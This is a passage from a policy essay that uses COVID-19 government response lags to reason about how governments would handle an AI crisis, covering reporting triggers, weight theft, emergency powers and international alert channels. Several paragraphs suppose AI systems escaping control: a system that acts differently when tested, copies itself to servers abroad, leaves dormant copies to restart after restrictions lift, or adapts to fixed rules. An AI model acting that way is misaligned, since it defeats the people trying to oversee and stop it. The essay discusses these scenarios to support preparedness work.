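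4. They would therefore take weeks to act, and some would take weeks longer than others.
5. The crisis would grow much worse in that time.

The trackers record the delay in government responses. The explanation for that delay is an interpretation, though the case histories and the studies of policy diffusion support it fairly well. The claim that an AI crisis would follow the same pattern is a prediction, which looks right for some kinds of AI crisis and wrong for others.

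### What may carry over

Early signs of an AI crisis could be at least as ambiguous as those of the pandemic. Chinese experts took 20 days from the first public report to confirm, in January 2020, that people were infecting each other, even though doctors knew what they were looking for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND, found no consensus on which abilities could let an AI system escape human control, or on the best warning signs. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use.

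Some measures for containing an AI system would be more disruptive than closing schools. Gruetzemacher sorts these measures into three classes. The mildest includes closer monitoring and automatic kill switches, the next includes shutting down networks and cutting off computing power, and the most severe includes shutting down power supplies and factories. Leaders who hesitated to close schools for a few weeks would probably hesitate longer to shut down power supplies.

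Some laws make officials wait for visible harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note that California's SB 53 makes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let the thief run it) reportable only if it causes death, injury or property damage. Most of the EU's definitions of a serious incident also require harm. A developer could notice the theft long before anyone could see its effects, so these rules set the start of an incident late, much like dating a pandemic from its first death.

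Governments would probably also copy each other in an AI crisis, as they did during COVID-19, because a government that is unsure what an incident means has good reason to watch what others do. But copying takes time, which governments may not have in an AI crisis.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The WannaCry attack of May 2017, described in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, 2026), shows how fast harmful software can spread. WannaCry locked the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. Within a day it had reached more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. If it started on one computer and spread at a constant exponential rate, the number of infected computers doubled about every 80 minutes. On the evening of the attack, an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

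A restriction imposed even two days after WannaCry began would have come too late. The attack exploited a known flaw, so the time to act was beforehand. In a crisis this fast, a government's preparations matter far more than its response lag.

Other harms have no first case from which to measure a response lag. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues call such a harm a standing condition, because it continues across a large population without a clear beginning or end. Any start date chosen for measuring the lag would therefore be arbitrary.

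An AI crisis may also require fewer people to change their behaviour. A stay-at-home order works only if millions of people follow it, whereas an order to switch off a model may need the cooperation of only one company. Chatham House notes that a few firms, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced models, make the chips and rent out the computing power, although one of its examples, the chipmaker TSMC, is Taiwanese. Stopping a few firms should be cheaper and quicker than confining a population, if the AI system still depends on those firms.

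Finally, an AI system might work against the response. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other devices and start again once the authorities relax their restrictions. The virus could also return after a lockdown, but not deliberately. With such a system, the day a government reaches its policy threshold may be a poor indicator of when the danger ends.

### What a three-week gap would mean

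In Ma and colleagues' data, a quarter of countries passed a stringency index of 80 within 12 days of their first case, and a quarter took more than 33. Over the 21 days in between, a harm that doubles every T days grows by a factor of

2^(21/T)

| Assumed doubling time | Growth by day 12 | Growth by day 33 | Growth over the 21-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
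| 7 days | 3.3-fold | 26-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 days | 16-fold | 2,048-fold | 128-fold |
| 1 day | 4,096-fold | 8.6 billion-fold | About 2 million-fold |

These doubling times are assumptions, because nobody has measured one for a cross-border AI crisis, and the harm might not grow steadily. The last row also shows that fast growth can't continue for long. If a harm began with one victim and doubled daily, the number of victims would exceed the world's population by day 33.

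The gap between governments' response times matters most when the doubling time is between a day and a few weeks. Three weeks make little difference if growth is much slower, and if it is much faster, the harm is done before either government acts.

The gap between the quartiles depends on the starting event. Ma and colleagues' quartiles are 18 and 61 days when counted from each government's first measure of any kind, a gap of 43 days. But if every government learned of an AI crisis on the same day, the spread of calendar dates would be a better guide. The dates of school closures had a standard deviation of 7.2 days, which would put the quartiles about 10 days apart if the dates followed a bell curve. A crisis that doubled every week would grow roughly 3-fold over a gap of 10 days, 8-fold over 21 days and 71-fold over 43 days.

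Governments also lost time together, which these gaps don't measure. On average, schools closed 77 days after the first public report of the outbreak. A harm that doubled every week would grow 2,048-fold in that time, so acting earlier as a group could matter much more than helping the slow governments catch up with the fast ones.

### Crises that need every government, and crises that need one

Suppose an AI system can copy itself to servers in any country. If nine governments shut it down and a tenth does not, it can keep operating in the tenth country. In such a slowest-country crisis, the harm continues until every government whose action is needed has acted. The spread of Artex after its removal from GitHub suggests that a freely downloadable model could also cause this kind of crisis.

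In a fastest-country crisis, one or two governments can end the harm because they have authority over something the system needs, such as its chips, its cloud service or its developer. The simplest example is a chatbot that runs only on its maker's computers.

The same ten governments would produce very different outcomes in the two cases. Assume that their lags are independent and follow the distribution in Ma and colleagues' data. The chance that at least one takes more than 33 days is

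1 − 0.75^10 = 94%

If all ten governments have to act, the crisis will therefore almost certainly last more than 33 days. If any one of them can end it alone, it will probably be over in under two weeks, because there is also a 94% chance that at least one acts within 12 days. With only two governments, the chance that the crisis ends within 12 days is 44% if either can end it and 6% if both must act.

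If the slowest of the ten countries takes 60 days instead of 40, a crisis that ends only when the slowest country acts will last 20 days longer. If harm doubles every three days, that means about 100 times as much harm. The delay doesn't affect a crisis that ends as soon as the fastest country acts. The spread in lags is therefore a central problem for planners in the first kind of crisis but hardly matters in the second.

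(Real governments watch each other, so their lags would not be independent. That should bring the fastest and slowest closer together.)

A fastest-country crisis carries its own risk, because the outcome depends on the few governments with control. If only the US government can order a developer to stop, the median of 148 countries is a poor guide to what will happen, and the history of the failed American COVID-19 test is more relevant. The governments with control may also have the most to lose from using it. Chatham House reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, lobbied successfully to weaken the EU AI Act's requirements for the large models that other AI products are built on.

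A crisis can also change from one type to the other. While a dangerous model exists only on its developer's servers, one government can stop it. Once someone has stolen the weights and shared them, many governments may have to act, so acting before the theft is far more useful than acting after it.

The opposite change could happen if governments could control chips remotely. Chatham House mentions chips that report where and how their owners use them, although nobody makes them at scale yet. Gruetzemacher suggests that states that can't agree on a response might violate each other's sovereignty to stop an AI system that has spread.

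New Zealand and Taiwan could protect their residents from the virus by controlling their borders. A country connected to the internet has no equally good barrier. In an AI crisis where the harm depends on the slowest country to respond, a fast government would therefore gain less from its speed than it did in 2020.

### Which delays the proposals would shorten

#### Finding the problem

Italy lost 21 days before anyone found the virus spreading there. Mandatory reporting by AI developers is meant to shorten this stage. As Gomez and colleagues point out, it makes sense because developers are usually the only people who can see a hazard early, and they have the least incentive to report it.

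Gomez and colleagues propose that three kinds of event should trigger international escalation before any harm occurs: an AI system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a system. They took the idea from WHO's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox.

The full set of eight criteria, tested on ten incidents, called for international coordination in five, an alert in two and no international response in three. One of the three, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, was ruled out because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Requiring that confirmation resembles the Italian rule that doctors should test patients with a link to China. Such filters save effort but can miss a crisis that begins somewhere unexpected.

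The result for the sexualised images made with Grok is also weakly supported. Gomez and colleagues classify the incident as severe enough to escalate when they consider all the images together. But on their numerical scale it reached at most level 3 in any category of harm, and escalation for severity requires level 4. The scale can't add up harms of different kinds. A fixed cut-off can exclude a serious case, as with the cut-off of 80 on the stringency index.

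One proposal for harms that are always present at some level is to copy banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. An alarm triggered by any harm at all would never switch off. To set such limits, AI developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and publish continuous data, and so far they publish only occasional snapshots.

#### Deciding that it is an emergency

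Agreeing in advance on what triggers an emergency response to an AI crisis could help governments avoid a repeat of the weeks of inaction that followed WHO's COVID-19 emergency declaration. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control over an AI system should start an emergency response, and they want developers to write escalation procedures and practise them. Chatham House goes further and recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions defined in advance. Officials could then demand data, restrict a system temporarily and open international channels.

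Making the trigger automatic is important because a committee that has to interpret it can delay the response. WHO's emergency committee had written criteria in January 2020 and still needed an extra week.

Gruetzemacher would automate only some responses. For accidental failures, such as several AI systems competing for resources faster than people can follow, he proposes circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These could cut the lag to almost nothing. Against a system that deliberately resists control, he prefers escalating steps that officials authorise, because the system may adapt to a fixed rule.

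Pre-set triggers can also miss risks that nobody foresaw. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that uncertainty about AI risks calls for a nimble approach, with better-informed policymakers and a fast response. This is sensible, but governments could have been given the same advice in February 2020, and advice alone does not ensure a fast response.

Someone must also have the authority to declare an international emergency. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian worker, raises the question of who would have that authority for AI. WHO's Director-General had it in 2020, but that didn't lead to quick action. Ma and colleagues found that most countries that reached a high level of restrictions did so only after 11 March, apart from a few in Asia. A declaration probably won't save much time unless it comes with obligations.

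#### Knowing whose job it is

National plans and exercises could prevent disputes like the one between Rome and Lombardy over who should have sealed off the towns near Bergamo. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set out severity levels and a four-phase response. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* recommends that Australia follow this example.

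*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND, in which participants play a committee of the US National Security Council. South Korea's rehearsal before COVID-19 may have saved time, but we can't separate its effect from that of the reforms after MERS.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether governments have an emergency plan that covers AI, have agreed how their agencies will coordinate, and have held an AI exercise since 2024. These are reasonable things to check, but they may not predict how well a government will respond. The Global Health Security Index also looked reasonable when it ranked the United States first and Britain second before COVID-19.

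The EU's code of practice calls for developers to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds their highest risk tier, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Officials could use these estimates to prepare before anything goes wrong, which would be a negative lag in the terms of the COVID-19 studies.

#### Warning other governments

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. In mid-November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of which incidents would qualify, who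 would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The White House calls it a channel for "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement uses "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

WHO alerted all governments within five days of learning of the COVID-19 outbreak. Most of the delay came after that alert, so an alert channel would have saved little time in 2020.

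An alert channel could save more time in an AI crisis than in a pandemic like COVID-19, because the first government to know might have reasons to keep quiet. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes fierce competition over models and American accusations that Chinese companies steal AI technology. The channel might also prevent a dangerous mistake that was not a risk with Italy's COVID-19 outbreak. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one country could misread a technical failure in the other as an attack.

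Contact points below the level of national leaders may be just as useful. During WannaCry, some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because they had not received central advice in time. Chatham House suggests that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, could host rapid-response teams from allied countries. Global Biz Outlook's *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency* recommends that every government have a round-the-clock contact point.

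For slowest-country crises, Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements in advance. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The draft saved time in the eventual negotiations, but it was not what made governments willing to adopt it.

### Too pessimistic or too optimistic?

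COVID-19 may be too gloomy a guide, because governments had to restrict whole populations and most had little recent practice. Ordering a single developer to act is a much smaller decision. Chatham House argues that narrow technical crises are easier to coordinate than broad ones because people trust the relevant experts and can work through informal contacts. It cites the response to the WannaCry cyberattack, and contrasts COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08, when all the major economies suffered at once and central banks already had the necessary powers.

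But these comparisons are weak evidence about speed. Chatham House picked three crises for their variety and judges them mainly by whether lasting institutions followed. WannaCry stopped spreading because one person bought a domain name, so we can infer very little from it about how quickly governments would have stopped it.

The pandemic record is also probably too optimistic a guide to an AI crisis. In 2020 governments had public health laws, laboratories, an international organisation with a duty to warn them and more than a century of experience with infectious disease. AI has few equivalents. Chatham House finds that governments lack the expertise, computing resources and legal authority to evaluate companies' models independently. It attributes much of the failure over COVID-19 to contested origins, politicised expertise and governments blaming one another. An AI incident between rival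 powers could easily involve all three.

The pandemic is probably too pessimistic a guide to a crisis caused by a harmful AI product that one company can switch off, and too optimistic a guide to one caused by an AI system that has spread to computers in many countries. The second case is more worrying for planners, because the COVID-19 lags would then be closer to a best case than to an average.

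### False alarms and abuse

Faster triggers produce more false alarms, especially when real crises are rare. Suppose one incident in 1,000 starts a crisis, and a trigger detects 95% of these but also goes off in 1% of the other incidents. Out of 1,000 incidents, it would give about one true alarm and ten false ones, so about 9% of its alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but the problem remains whenever crises are much rarer than ordinary incidents.

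The rule that compares the cost of acting with the damage from delay justifies a measure at a 9% chance only if the measure would prevent damage worth more than about 11 times its cost. Pausing one model for two days could easily pass this test, but shutting down a national network might not. Automatic triggers therefore best suit cheap measures that officials can quickly reverse, leaving expensive ones to human judgement.

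The rule becomes dangerous when the feared damage is enormous, because even a tiny probability then seems to justify almost any restriction. An official might claim, for example, that an AI system could kill everyone. A government could exploit this by describing online criticism as AI-driven manipulation and shutting down the sites that carry it. In the pandemic, restrictions spread between governments more readily than decisions to lift them, so a needless restriction could spread and then persist.

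Chatham House proposes limiting emergency powers through courts, outside scrutiny and strict transparency. Courts can review the first decision later without delaying it, as the New Zealand High Court did with the lockdown. An automatic expiry date would also help, because officials would have to justify an extension to keep a rule in place.

Gruetzemacher suggests making shutdowns less harmful by protecting food, medicine and power supplies. Leaders would then be more willing to order a necessary shutdown, but also an unnecessary one, so this preparation makes legal limits more important.
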